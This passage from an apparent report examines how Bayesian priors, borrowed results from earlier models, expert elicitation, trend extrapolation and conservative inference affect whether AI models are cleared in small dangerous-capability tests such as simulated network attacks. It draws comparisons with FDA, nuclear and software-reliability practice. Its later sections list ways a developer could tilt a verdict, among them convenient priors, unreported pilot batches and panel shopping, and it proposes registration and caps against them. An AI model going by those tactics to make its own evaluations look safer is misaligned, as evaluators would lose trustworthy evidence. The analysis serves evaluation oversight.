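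The narrow prior did little harm in that comparison because each model had answered about 8,000 questions, enough data to outweigh it. With 12 old trials and two new ones, the same prior would give nearly the same answer as giving the old trials full weight. Results from two or three earlier models provide very little information about how far the next one might differ from them, so the evaluator's assumption about the spread would determine how much to borrow, much as α does in a power prior.

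Luettgau and colleagues hope to extend their approach by storing what evaluators have learned about models' abilities and using it as the prior for later tests. They also suggest using one model's results to predict those of an untested model from the same developer. The GPT-6 Astra results would have worked well for this and the GPT-5.6 Sol results badly, even though all three models came from OpenAI within months of each other.

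### A prior that can drop the old data

A robust mixture prior guards against such jumps by keeping part of its weight on a default prior. Schmidli and colleagues introduced a widely used version in 2014. As *hdbayes* (2025), a guide to software for borrowing, describes it, the prior is

w × (prior from old data) + (1 − w) × (default prior),

where w is the starting weight of the old data. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets the two parts as competing models, one of which borrows the old results while the other ignores them. The weight on the default prior expresses how sceptical the analyst is about the old data.

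The new results then shift weight towards whichever part gave them the higher probability, as with the average of two experts' priors. In the 50% example, the part based on the old data is Beta(1, 13) and the default is uniform. Under Beta(1, 13), the probability of two successes in two trials is 1/14 × 2/15, or about 1%. Under the uniform prior it is 1/3, which is 35 times as high. If each part starts with half the weight, the weight on the old data therefore falls from 50% to 1/36, or 2.8%. The exceedance probability is then about 85%, close to the 87.5% from ignoring the old data.

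If the new model instead fails twice, the weight of the old data rises to 72%, because Beta(1, 13) gives two failures a probability of 87%, compared with 33% under the uniform prior.

| New model's first two trials | Borrow everything | Borrow nothing | Even mixture | Weight of old data in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 successes | 0.4% | 87.5% | 85% | 2.8% |
| 1 success | 0.05% | 50% | 36% | 27% |
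| 0 successes | 0.003% | 12.5% | 3.5% | 72% |

The final column gives the probability that the mixture puts on the part that counts all the old trials. As *Qualify-Then-Borrow* (2026) points out, this is not the share of old trials that the analysis has borrowed. A weight of 72% therefore means a 72% probability on the part that counts all 12 failures, rather than a count of 72% of them.

The mixture works well when the new model succeeds but offers less protection when it fails, which is when a developer might clear it. After two failures, the exceedance probability is 3.5%, so a developer with a 5% cut-off would clear the model. Yet a model with a success rate of exactly 50% fails twice in a row a quarter of the time. With the uniform prior alone, the developer would need four failures in a row, which such a model produces only 6% of the time.

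The starting weight also matters. *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (2017) gives the old data a weight of 90% and the uniform part 10%. In the 50% example, the exceedance probability would then be 5.01% before the new model's first trial, barely above the cut-off. After two successes it would be 70%, lower than with an even mixture but still far too high to clear the model. An evaluator who expects occasional jumps in ability could hardly justify giving the old data a starting weight of 90%.

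In the ten-trial example with a 10% threshold, mixing the Beta(1, 19) prior equally with the uniform prior makes the model harder to clear. After ten failures, the exceedance probability is 4.7% under Beta(1, 19) alone but 8.0% under the mixture, so the developer no longer clears the model. To bring the mixture's figure below 5%, the older model would need at least 28 straight failures, the same number a developer using a uniform prior would need to clear the older model itself.

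### Checking the prior against the data

As with the Active Site forecasts, an evaluator can check a borrowed prior by calculating how probable the new results were under it. Statisticians call a very improbable result a prior-data conflict, and it gives the evaluator a reason to stop borrowing.

*On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* illustrates this with the secukinumab trial, in which one of the six placebo patients responded, the most likely result under the borrowed Beta(11, 32) prior. In the paper's hypothetical alternative, four of the six responded. The probability of this result is 4.3% under the borrowed prior and 14.3% under a uniform one, which suggests some conflict between the borrowed prior and the data. Without a robust part, the borrowed prior would still dominate, and the estimated response rate would be 31% even though two-thirds of the patients had responded.

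Six patients are too few to show whether the prior is wrong. Under the borrowed prior, the probability of four or more responses is about 5%, which is borderline by the usual standard. A mixture prior that started with half its weight on the old data would only lower that weight to 23%.

The check has similar trouble with ten trials of a network attack. Suppose an evaluator borrows a Beta(1, 19) prior and will reject it if the probability, under that prior, of getting at least the observed number of successes is below 5%. Rejection then requires at least three successes, because the probability is 11% for two or more and 3.3% for three or more. A new model with a 20% success rate, four times the prior mean, would have only a 32% chance of triggering the check.

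A more basic problem is that the check can never flag a result that leads to clearance. Under Beta(1, 19), ten failures in ten trials is the most likely result, so it never counts as a conflict. Any result that conflicts with the prior includes several successes, and one success is enough to prevent clearance.

Evidence that a prior is too optimistic therefore has to come from outside the ten trials. *Qualify-Then-Borrow* argues for judging an external source on more than its agreement with the new results, and applies the mixture only to sources that qualify. For AI models, an evaluator could check whether the earlier and new models had the same tools, token limit and starting access, and whether the developer had substantially changed the training between them.

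Related tasks with more trials can also help, but the choice of tasks matters. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on short network attack exercises and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. On exercises in avoiding detection, they scored 51% and 52%. The models differed more clearly on one of Irregular's scenarios, which GPT-6 Astra solved and no OpenAI model had solved before. An evaluator who saw only the exercise scores might have concluded that the two models were nearly interchangeable.

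The short exercises would also have been a poor source for a prior about GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which scored 94% on them but never broke into Zero Energy. Irregular's overall assessment would have led an evaluator to expect too little of GPT-6 Astra, because it found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Irregular and AISI may have meant different things by a hardened target, and an evaluator who borrows from another organisation's tests has to check for such differences.

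### Moving the prior along a trend

Newer models are usually more capable, so an evaluator could shift a borrowed prior upwards instead of only weakening it. The evaluator could base the size of the shift on a trend in earlier results. For example, AISI measures the length of hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take human experts. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

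Turning the trend into a prior also requires an assumption about how much each doubling improves the success rate on a fixed task. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling triples the odds of success. An older model with a 5% success rate has odds of 1 to 19. If the doubling time is 4.7 months, a new model released four months later has about 2.5 times those odds, or an expected success rate of about 12%.

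This modest change affects the decision in the ten-trial example. Raising the prior's mean from 5% to 12%, with a kept at 1, changes the prior from Beta(1, 19) to about Beta(1, 7.5). The exceedance probability after ten failures then rises from 4.7% to 16%, and the developer doesn't clear the model.

The trend itself is uncertain. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which would put the expected success rate in the illustration at about 8%. The later estimate of 4.7 months seemed stable, since leaving out any single model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by a wide margin. Leaving out models one at a time shows how much the estimate depends on each of them, but cannot show whether the next model will follow the trend.

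AISI cautions that its fitted curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". The curve comes from short, self-contained tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI doesn't use its simulated networks to estimate the trend, so applying the trend to a network like Zero Energy means extrapolating to a different kind of test.

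The Zero Energy results also show that a jump between models can far exceed a trend. After 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is 78%. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 12 of 12 runs, the upper bound on its rate would be 22%. Even the step from 22% to 78% multiplies the odds of success by about 12, compared with 2.5 in the illustration. OpenAI released the two models only about four months apart.

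An evaluator could use a mixture prior, with one part that follows the trend from earlier models and a uniform part that covers sudden jumps. A few successes would shift most of the weight to the uniform part, but after a few failures it would stay on the trend, and the verdict would again depend on the probability the evaluator gave to a jump before the test.

Because models tend to improve, an earlier model's successes are also better evidence about a new model than its failures are. If an older model has broken into a network, a newer one from the same developer probably can too, unless its training has made it worse at the task or more inclined to refuse. If the older model failed, the newer one may have gained the missing ability. Evaluators therefore have better grounds for using old results in a prior when those results suggest that the new model is dangerous than when they suggest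 that it is safe.

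## How do medicine, nuclear power and software safety restrict priors?

An evaluator who builds a prior chooses which experts and earlier models to use and how much to discount the earlier results. In a ten-trial test, any of these choices can reverse the verdict. Other fields face the same problem when they add old evidence to a small amount of new data. Medical regulators want companies to agree on a prior before the trial starts. Nuclear engineers base their priors on the failure records of many plants, and some software assessors use the least favourable prior that fits what they know.

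### What the FDA asks of a sponsor

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies can sell new drugs and medical devices. The company seeking approval, called the sponsor, may use an informative prior in its trial if it convinces the agency that the prior is reasonable. The FDA's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) is final, but its *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is a draft marked "Not for Implementation". Both contain recommendations that are not legally binding.

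For device trials, the sponsor and the FDA agree on the prior and the statistical model before the trial begins. The FDA warns that changing either later could undermine the results, and advises sponsors not to switch between Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods during a trial. For drugs, the draft guidance recommends that sponsors specify the full prior in the trial's protocol and justify it. It also says that sponsors can sometimes benefit from deciding how to borrow from earlier trials before they know those trials' results.

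The justification has to cover unfavourable evidence too. Under the 2026 draft, sponsors should set their rules for including studies before they search for any, and then explain each exclusion. The FDA's device guidance says priors based on expert opinion "can be problematic", because approval could be delayed if the agency's outside advisers disagree with the experts. The 2026 draft allows formal expert elicitation to help decide how much to borrow, but asks sponsors to consult the agency first.

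The device guidance also includes two numerical checks on a prior's strength. In the first, the sponsor calculates the probability that its claim is true before the trial. This should be lower than the probability required for success after the trial. In the hypothetical ten-trial test, the developer needs a 95% probability that the model's success rate is below 10%. A Beta(1, 19) prior already gives that claim a probability of 86.5%, which passes the check, while Beta(1, 29) gives it 95.3%, which fails.

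The second check estimates how many patients the prior adds. If a trial has n patients, the number borrowed is

n × V1/V2 − n,

where V1 is the posterior variance with a default prior and V2 is the posterior variance with the informative one. The FDA says a prior may be too informative if it borrows more patients than the trial enrols. After ten failures, Beta(1, 19) borrows about 47 trials when the uniform prior is the default, so it fails this check badly. (The figure is higher than the prior's effective sample size of 20 because the variance also shrinks as the estimate moves towards zero.) With a Beta(1, b) prior that passes the check, the developer would need at least 19 straight failures to clear a model, compared with 28 under the uniform prior.

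Finally, the FDA asks sponsors to run sensitivity analyses, repeating the calculation with other reasonable priors. For trials that borrow, the draft recommends that the final report show results with different amounts of borrowing.

### Estimating error rates by simulation

The FDA usually recommends that sponsors of Bayesian device trials simulate them in advance. The sponsor sets the device's true performance at the borderline value where the FDA should still reject it, simulates many trials, and analyses each one with the planned prior. The share of trials that succeed is the type I error rate, the chance of approving a device that should fail. Repeating the simulation with a good device gives the trial's power.

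The table shows how often three rules would clear models with different true success rates, using the 10% threshold and 5% cut-off. These figures can be calculated directly because the test has a single success rate.

| True success rate | Uniform prior, 28 trials, no successes allowed | Beta(1, 19), 10 trials, none allowed | Beta(1, 19), 30 trials, one allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 57% | 82% | 88% |
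| 5% | 24% | 60% | 55% |
| 10% | 5% | 35% | 18% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 11% | 1% |

With the informative prior, ten trials are enough to clear most models that have a 2% success rate. But the ten-trial rule also clears one in nine models that have a 20% success rate, which is twice the threshold.

Drug trials that use ordinary statistics almost always limit the type I error rate to 2.5%. In its device guidance, the FDA accepts that a higher rate may be appropriate when the prior information is good. Its 2026 draft guidance goes further by letting a sponsor and the agency agree that a trial doesn't need to meet a fixed type I error rate. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, still interprets the draft more as a demand for justification than as simple permission to use Bayesian methods.

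When a trial has no fixed type I error rate, the sponsor can instead estimate how often a positive conclusion would be correct. To do this, the sponsor draws possible true effects from a "design prior", simulates a trial for each, and analyses the results with the "analysis prior" it plans to use for the real trial. The FDA recommends trying several design priors, including pessimistic ones.

Suppose the developer in the ten-trial example uses Beta(1, 19) as its analysis prior, and so clears every model that fails all ten trials. If real models' success rates also follow Beta(1, 19), 4.7% of the cleared models will have success rates above the threshold. The figure is 13.5% if they follow Beta(1, 9) and 31% if they follow a uniform distribution. The 5% cut-off therefore limits errors only if the analysis prior is about right.

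The draft also advises against using the type I error rate to measure how much a prior borrows. One reason is that a sponsor who borrows has already assumed that the drug probably works, so judging the prior as if the drug had no effect is inconsistent. The other is that many methods borrow less when the new results disagree with the old ones, which limits the damage from a wrong prior. In a ten-trial capability test, these methods wouldn't borrow less after ten failures, because the failures agree with an optimistic prior. Despite the first reason, someone who worries that the prior is wrong will still want to know how the analysis performs if it is.

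### The Rebyota approval

In 2022 the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment made from donated stool that prevents repeat infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*. Its maker, Rebiotix, had planned two large phase 3 trials. Recruitment was difficult, partly because the FDA had chosen not to enforce some of its rules on stool transplants, so patients could get similar treatments outside a trial. Rebiotix instead proposed a single phase 3 trial that would borrow data from its smaller phase 2 trial.

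According to the FDA's briefing document on Rebyota, the agency considered the two trials similar enough to combine but not identical. It accepted a hierarchical model that borrowed less if their results differed. The table shows how many patients stayed free of infection for eight weeks.

| | Rebyota | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 (borrowed) | 25 of 39 (64%) | 19 of 43 (44%) |
| Phase 3 | 126 of 177 (71%) | 53 of 85 (62%) |
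| Estimate from the hierarchical model | 71% | 57% |

Rebiotix had two targets for the probability that Rebyota was better than placebo. A probability of 99.93% would count as evidence equal to two good trials, and 97.5% as evidence equal to one. The result was 99.1%, which met only the lower target.

The trial met the lower target only because it borrowed phase 2 data. With uniform priors and no borrowing, the phase 3 results give a probability of about 92%, which misses both targets. The phase 2 data lowered the estimated success rate on placebo from 62% to 57%, which made the treatment look more effective. But even counting every phase 2 patient in full would have given a probability of only about 99.5%, so no amount of borrowing would have reached the higher target.

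The FDA could also check how much the answer depended on details of the data. The two trials had defined their patient groups differently, and an early version of the phase 2 data had wrongly left out six patients. Rebiotix's original analysis gave 98.6%. The agency asked for a new analysis with matching definitions, which gave the 99.1%. Two other ways of choosing which patients to count gave 98.6% and 99.7%, and all of these results led to the same conclusion.

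### Sceptical and enthusiastic priors

Statisticians can ask whether a result would persuade people who started with opposite views, instead of looking for one correct prior. A sceptical prior gives a large benefit a low probability, and an enthusiastic prior gives it a higher one. If a trial convinces even the sceptic that a drug works, the choice of prior no longer matters much. Similarly, a disappointing trial is more convincing if it changes the enthusiast's mind.

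The FDA suggests that a sceptical prior could suit a drug whose close relatives have repeatedly failed, but notes that such priors have not been standard practice in drug development. Sceptical priors can also help when a sponsor looks at the results partway through a trial. Early results are sometimes good by luck, and with a sceptical prior only very strong ones will stop the trial early for success. An enthusiastic prior protects against abandoning a trial too soon after poor early results.

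A dangerous capability evaluation has to support the claim that the model is below the threshold, so the sceptic is the person who expects it to be above. Suppose the sceptic uses Beta(2, 8) and the enthusiast uses Beta(1, 19). After ten failures, only the enthusiast clears the model. The sceptic would need 37 straight failures to clear it. The enthusiast would need six successes in ten trials to be 95% sure that the model is above the threshold, so few ten-trial results would persuade both of them.

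### Why medical priors are easier to defend

Medical devices often change gradually. The FDA explains that they usually work by physical means and affect one part of the body, so an earlier version can be a good guide to a new one with minor changes. New AI models can differ much more from their predecessors, as GPT-6 Astra did from GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy.

A regulator can also check how similar two trials of the same treatment are. In the Rebyota case, both trials tested the same product in the same formulation, and the FDA could compare their patients, doses and definitions of success. The draft still recommends discounting earlier results when the patients differ. It gives the example of a trial in children that borrows from successful trials in adults. If the adult results counted in full, they would often be enough to show that the drug benefits children before any child had taken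 it, and the children's results would hardly matter.

The FDA also has access to evidence that a sponsor might prefer to leave out, because companies that need its permission to test an unapproved device must submit a complete report of earlier investigations. Its statisticians check the calculations themselves. The agency then decides whether to approve the product, whereas AI developers make the final decision about their own models.

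### Nuclear power: a prior from the whole industry

Safety equipment at a nuclear plant rarely fails, so the plant's own records may contain only one or two failures of a given component, or none. Engineers still need its failure rate for a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how accidents could develop. The model starts from an event such as a loss of outside power and follows what happens if the pumps, valves or generators that should respond don't work. Each component failure has its own probability.

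The *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers how to estimate failure probabilities from a nuclear plant's own records and other sources. A common method is to build the prior from industry-wide failure data and update it with the plant's own results.

In a hypothetical example, backup diesel generators at many similar plants fail to start 1% of the time on average. The failure rate varies from plant to plant, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. By the same formula that converts the spread between AI models into a number of trials, the prior for one more plant is worth about 200 attempts to start the generator. That is roughly a Beta(2, 198) distribution. (Here the "successes" that the distribution counts are failures to start.)

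Suppose the plant's generator failed twice in 50 attempts. Its own record gives an estimated failure rate of 4%, but the posterior is Beta(4, 246), with a mean of 1.6%. If it had never failed in those 50 attempts, the estimate would be 0.8% rather than zero, and the 95% upper bound would be 1.9%, compared with an exact bound of 5.8% from the plant's record alone.

The prior affects the estimate more than the plant's own data does, and engineers can defend it because they can measure how much plants differ. If the standard deviation between plants were 2 percentage points instead of 0.7, the prior would carry only as much weight as about 24 attempts, and the estimate after two failures would be 3.0%. Engineers can use records from dozens of plants to judge which figure is closer to the truth, but an evaluator with results from two or three earlier AI models has to guess.

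The equipment is also fairly stable, since a generator of a given design does much the same job every year. Components do wear out, though, and the handbook has a chapter on trends and ageing. The data also come from outside the plant under assessment. Idaho National Laboratory's *Other Documents* page lists the handbook among the methods used for the updates on its nuclear operating experience site.

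An industry-wide prior can still hide a problem at one plant. The generator that failed twice in 50 attempts may be badly maintained, with a true failure rate of 4%, but the prior lowers the estimate to less than half of that. A check for conflict between the prior and the data wouldn't help much, because the Beta(2, 198) prior gives a 10% chance of two or more failures in 50 attempts.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

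Software assessors may have some reason to trust a system but be unable to justify a complete prior. For example, they might have inspected its design and be fairly sure that it almost never fails, but have no basis for saying how likely each possible failure rate is. If they chose a Beta distribution for convenience, they would be adding beliefs they don't hold, and those beliefs can determine the conclusion when a test finds no failures.

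*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the assessor uses whichever one gives the least favourable answer to the question at hand.

In the ten-trial example, suppose the model fails every trial, the threshold is 10%, and the evaluator can defend only the belief that the model's success rate is at most 1% with probability θ. To find the highest possible exceedance probability, the evaluator must work out where the worst prior puts its probability.

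The prior must place a share θ of its probability on success rates between 0 and 1%. Ten failures are more likely at low success rates than at high ones, so the worst prior puts all of θ at exactly 1%, where ten failures are least likely within that range, with probability 0.99^10, or 0.904.

The remaining share, 1 − θ, can lie anywhere above 1%. Any part of it between 1% and 10% would count in the model's favour, so the worst prior puts none there. Above the threshold, ten failures are most probable just over 10%, so all of the remaining share goes there. The probability of ten failures is then almost 0.9^10, or 0.349. By Bayes' rule, the worst-case exceedance probability is

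0.349(1 − θ) / [0.904θ + 0.349(1 − θ)].

With θ = 0.5, this is 28%. To bring it below 5%, the evaluator needs θ to be about 0.88.

| Belief θ that the rate is at most 1% | Worst case before testing | Worst case after ten failures | Straight failures needed to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 78% | 54 |
| 50% | 50% | 28% | 31 |
| 80% | 20% | 8.8% | 17 |
| 90% | 10% | 4.1% | 8 |

The method can be less strict than the alternatives. An evaluator who is 90% sure can clear the model after eight failures, compared with 28 under the uniform prior. But readers can see what the verdict depends on, and they only have to decide whether the 90% is justified.

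### How much of a prior can the evaluator defend?

Conservative inference also shows that the Beta(1, 19) result depends heavily on the exact shape of the distribution. Beta(1, 19) gives a 17% probability to success rates of 1% or less. If the evaluator can defend only that fact, the probability that the success rate exceeds the threshold after ten failures could be as high as 65%, compared with 4.7% under the full distribution.

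Other facts about the distribution would be more useful. The best single one is that Beta(1, 19) gives an 86.5% probability to rates of 10% or less, but this still leaves a worst case of 13.5%. The test doesn't lower that figure because the worst prior puts its probability at 10% and just above it, and ten failures provide little evidence to distinguish these rates. If the evaluator can defend the distribution's figures for 1%, 5% and 10% together, the worst case is 8.4%, which is still too high to clear the model.

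The evaluator therefore needs to defend finer details of the curve, such as how it distributes probability above 10%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) makes the general point that the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor specifies more of the prior. Few experts could specify that much about a model they have never tested.

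A single success makes the conservative answer much worse. The evaluator's belief allows for a success rate of zero, and the worst prior now puts the probability θ at zero. A success would be impossible at that rate, so all the remaining probability is above the threshold and the worst-case exceedance probability is 100%, however large θ was. Zhao and colleagues avoid this extreme by also setting a lowest possible failure rate. If the evaluator sets the lowest possible success rate at 0.1%, the worst-case exceedance probability after one success in ten trials is 84% with θ = 0.88.

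The evaluator also has to find a new worst case for each question. With θ = 0.5, the worst prior for a 10% threshold puts all its probability at 1% and just above 10%. An evaluator who reused this prior for a 20% threshold would conclude that the model can't be above 20%. In the correct worst case for that threshold, the probability that the model is above 20% is 10.6%. Zhao and colleagues warn that this kind of mistake leads to unjustified optimism.

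These calculations assume that the trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative approach to tests whose results may be correlated, such as repeated attacks on one network.

### Self-driving cars and new versions

Zhao and colleagues applied their method to the safety of self-driving cars. In the United States in 2013, human drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. With ordinary statistics, a company's cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

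A company that was already 90% sure its cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million miles, while one that was 10% sure would need 476 million. The method requires many more miles once accidents happen. In an example with 43 fatalities and a slightly stricter safety target, even the company that was 90% sure would need about 79 billion miles, roughly 12 times as many as with a uniform prior.

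The car's software will usually change during that much driving, so Zhao and colleagues ask how far a safe record for one version supports the next. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, which is just enough for the company with the 90% belief. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If it is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. If it is 80% sure, the new version needs about 170 million, which is more than the 69 million it would need if the company could ignore the old version and apply its original 90% belief directly to the new one.

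For dangerous capabilities, the corresponding belief is that a new AI model is no better at the task than the old one. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that an older model's success rate is at most 1%, and 50% sure that the new model is no more capable. The older model has failed 30 trials and the new one has failed ten. Zhao and colleagues' formula then gives a worst-case exceedance probability of about 40% for the new model. If the evaluator is only 10% sure that the new model is no more capable, the old results provide no guaranteed support. Because AI models usually improve, low confidence is often realistic.

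### Where the belief comes from

Conservative inference is only as good as the assessor's starting belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this belief on the fraction of similar systems that turned out to be sound after passing similar checks. They also point to simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops a car when something goes wrong. Engineers can verify these with established methods, even if the machine-learning system that drives the car is too complex to verify.

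An AI developer has no comparable way to verify that a model lacks a capability, so it would have to rely on past cases. To support a θ of 0.88 for the ten-trial test, it would need a record of similar models in which about 22 of every 25 had success rates of 1% or less. Confirming a rate that low for one model takes about 300 trials in a row without a success, far more than testers usually run on a realistic simulated attack.

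## How could a developer choose a convenient prior, and what would prevent it?

Without a long record of similar models, a developer has little data to check its prior against. It also has a commercial interest in clearing the model, because doing so can avoid a delay or expensive safeguards. Even an honest developer can end up with a convenient prior if it repeatedly chooses the more favourable of two reasonable options.

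### Ways to tilt the verdict

In the hypothetical ten-trial test, the model fails every trial, and the developer clears it if the exceedance probability for a 10% threshold is below 5%. The table gives that probability under two options for each of six choices. In every row, only the option on the right clears the model.

| Choice | Less convenient option | More convenient option |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a prior worth 20 trials | Mean of 10%: 20% | Mean of 5%: 4.7% |
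| Weight of an older model's 20 failures | Half: 11% | Full: 3.8% |
| Which earlier models are comparable | One that failed 20 times and one that succeeded once in ten: 7.4% | Only the one that failed 20 times: 3.8% |
| Which experts to ask | An optimist, Beta(1, 19), and a pessimist, Beta(2, 8): 14% | Only the optimist: 4.7% |
| How to pool five identical Beta(1, 5) priors | Average them: 21% | Multiply them: 3.8% |
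| Scale for a uniform prior | Success in one attempt: 31% | At least one success in 20 attempts: 4.2% |

(The two rows on earlier models start from a uniform prior, and the row on comparable models counts the old trials in full.)

A reviewer might object to a large step, such as multiplying the experts' priors, but smaller steps attract less attention. Suppose the developer starts with a uniform prior and no borrowing. It could then switch to the Jeffreys prior and count an older model's 20 failures at half weight.

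| Initial prior | No borrowing | 20 old failures at half weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 31% | 11% |
| Jeffreys | 14% | 3.9%, clear |

A statistician could defend either change, but only the two together clear the model. A reviewer who examined the changes one at a time would conclude that each was harmless.

The developer has even more freedom if it chooses the prior after seeing the results. One success in ten trials clears the model under Beta(1, 36) but not under Beta(1, 19). A developer willing to switch from Beta(1, 19) to Beta(1, 36) would clear a model with a success rate of exactly 10% about 74% of the time, compared with 35% if it kept Beta(1, 19). This is a Bayesian form of p-hacking, which the UK Government's *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research* defines as manipulating data or analyses to get a statistically significant result, for example by trying several tests.

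### Registering the prior before any run

The simplest safeguard is for the developer to register its plan before the first run, by depositing a dated document that gives the prior, the cut-off, the number of trials and the definition of a success. UK Government guidance covers the same practice for public policy evaluations, including the registration of analysis plans. Registration exposes a developer that changes its prior after seeing the results, but it doesn't prevent the developer from choosing a convenient prior at the start, since it could register the Jeffreys prior and the half-weight borrowing together.

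Registration also has to come before pilot runs, because testers can otherwise count the same failures twice. Suppose an expert with a Beta(1, 9) prior hears that ten pilot runs failed and reasonably moves to Beta(1, 19). If the analyst then counts those ten runs again as the test, the exceedance probability is 4.7%, compared with 13.5% when they are counted once.

Unrecorded pilots also let a developer choose among batches. A model with a 10% success rate fails all ten trials in a batch 35% of the time. If the developer runs three batches and reports only the one with the fewest successes, it can report ten failures 72% of the time. A registry can't detect runs that nobody reports. An outside body could prevent them by building the test network and keeping it from the developer until the official test.

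A developer can also register a vague plan, such as "a prior based on expert judgement", or register several plans and publish only one. A useful registry would require an exact formula for the prior and list every plan a developer submits. Registration takes very little work, although testers who find a fault in the network have to amend the plan publicly and explain why.

### Changes to the plan at Active Site

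The Active Site trial, which compared novices with and without language models, shows how registration works when a study doesn't go as expected. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before the participants started. They added a detailed analysis plan later, but before unblinding, when researchers learn who was in which group.

By then they had replaced the planned main test, a z-test, with Fisher's exact test, because too few participants succeeded for the z-test's normal approximation to be reliable. The change didn't affect the conclusion, since the main result wasn't close to significant under either test. The P value was 0.76 with Fisher's test and would have been about 0.64 with the z-test.

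After the laboratory work ended but before unblinding, Hong and colleagues also lowered one of the criteria for success. They reduced it from 100 billion to 20 billion copies of the virus's genome per millilitre because participants had received only small volumes of the DNA they needed. This change could only add successes, but the researchers didn't know which group would benefit.

Registration also determined which result was the main one. Among participants who attended nearly every session, those with language models did significantly better at growing cells (P = 0.025). Among all participants, the difference fell just short of significance (P = 0.059). The plan had given priority to the analysis of all participants, so the researchers couldn't put the more striking result first without departing from the plan.

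Hong and colleagues added the Bayesian analysis, which was not part of the plan, because so few people had completed the tasks. They fitted four statistical models with "weakly informative" priors and chose the one that best predicted data left out of the fit. In the registered analysis, people with language models were 0.79 times as likely to complete the core tasks as people without them. The Bayesian analysis put this ratio at 1.32, with a 78% probability that the language models helped. Its estimate was higher partly because it also used results from the study's other tasks. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they point in opposite directions.

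The paper labels the Bayesian analysis post hoc, and the code is public, so others can repeat it with different priors. But nobody can know whether the researchers would have chosen the same model and priors before seeing the data.

Blinding protected the Active Site trial from biased changes, but a ten-trial test of one AI model has no second group. Anyone who knows that all ten runs failed already knows the result, and a stricter definition of success would directly lower the model's success rate. The closest substitute is to hide the outcomes from whoever sets the prior and the definition of success until both are final.

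### Letting an outside body set the prior

If an outside body sets the prior, the developer loses direct control over every choice in the first table. Outsiders sometimes reach different conclusions from the same evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

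The developer may still choose the outside panel that sets the prior. If one panel in three would produce a prior that clears the model, a developer that quietly consults four panels has about an 80% chance of finding at least one that would. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the panel. The developer may also control what the panel learns about the model's training and earlier results.

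Evaluators can be only partly independent of their funders. Two of the Active Site trial's funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body for AI developers), each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. Under a similar arrangement for setting priors, funders could influence the choice without anyone breaking a rule.

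Outside panels are also slow. SaferAI's fuller elicitation method can take up to a month. Panel members may also know less about a new model than the people who trained it.

### Limiting what a prior can do

A regulator could instead limit the prior's effective sample size. The table shows the effect of different caps for Beta(1, b) priors and a 10% threshold.

| Largest prior allowed | Straight failures needed | Chance of clearing a model with a 10% rate | Chance of clearing a model with a 2% rate |
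|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trials (uniform) | 28 | 5% | 57% |
| 5 trials | 25 | 7% | 60% |
| 10 trials | 20 | 12% | 67% |
| 15 trials | 15 | 21% | 74% |
| 20 trials | 10 | 35% | 82% |

Capping the prior's weight at five trials does little harm, but it saves the developer only three trials. Another natural rule is that the prior can't count for more than the real trials. Under that rule, a developer could clear a model after it fails 15 trials, and about a fifth of models whose success rate is exactly at the threshold would be cleared.

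Developers could evade a cap with a prior concentrated near zero, such as Beta(0.5, 9.5). The regulator would therefore also have to restrict the prior's shape, for example by requiring *a* to be at least 1.

Another rule, like one of the FDA's checks, would forbid any prior that clears a model without data. This rule excludes Beta(1, 36), so a developer could not use that prior to explain away one success. By itself, though, the rule is very weak. It allows Beta(1, 28), which gives an exceedance probability of 5.2% before the test and clears the model after it fails a single trial.

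A stricter version would require the prior to put at least a 50% probability on the model being above the threshold. With b a whole number, the strongest Beta(1, b) prior it would allow is Beta(1, 6), and clearing the model would take 23 straight failures. The prior's shape also matters, because Beta(0.1, 0.1) puts that probability at 59%, yet ten failures are still enough to clear a model.

### Publishing the alternatives and scoring the experts

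A developer could also publish the tipping point, the weakest prior that reverses the verdict, along with verdicts under several other priors. The calculations take minutes. In the two-step example above, readers would see that three of the four combinations don't clear the model. A developer could publish only favourable alternatives, so the regulator or registry should fix the list in advance. The developer would still make the decision, and could report that the verdict is fragile and clear the model anyway.

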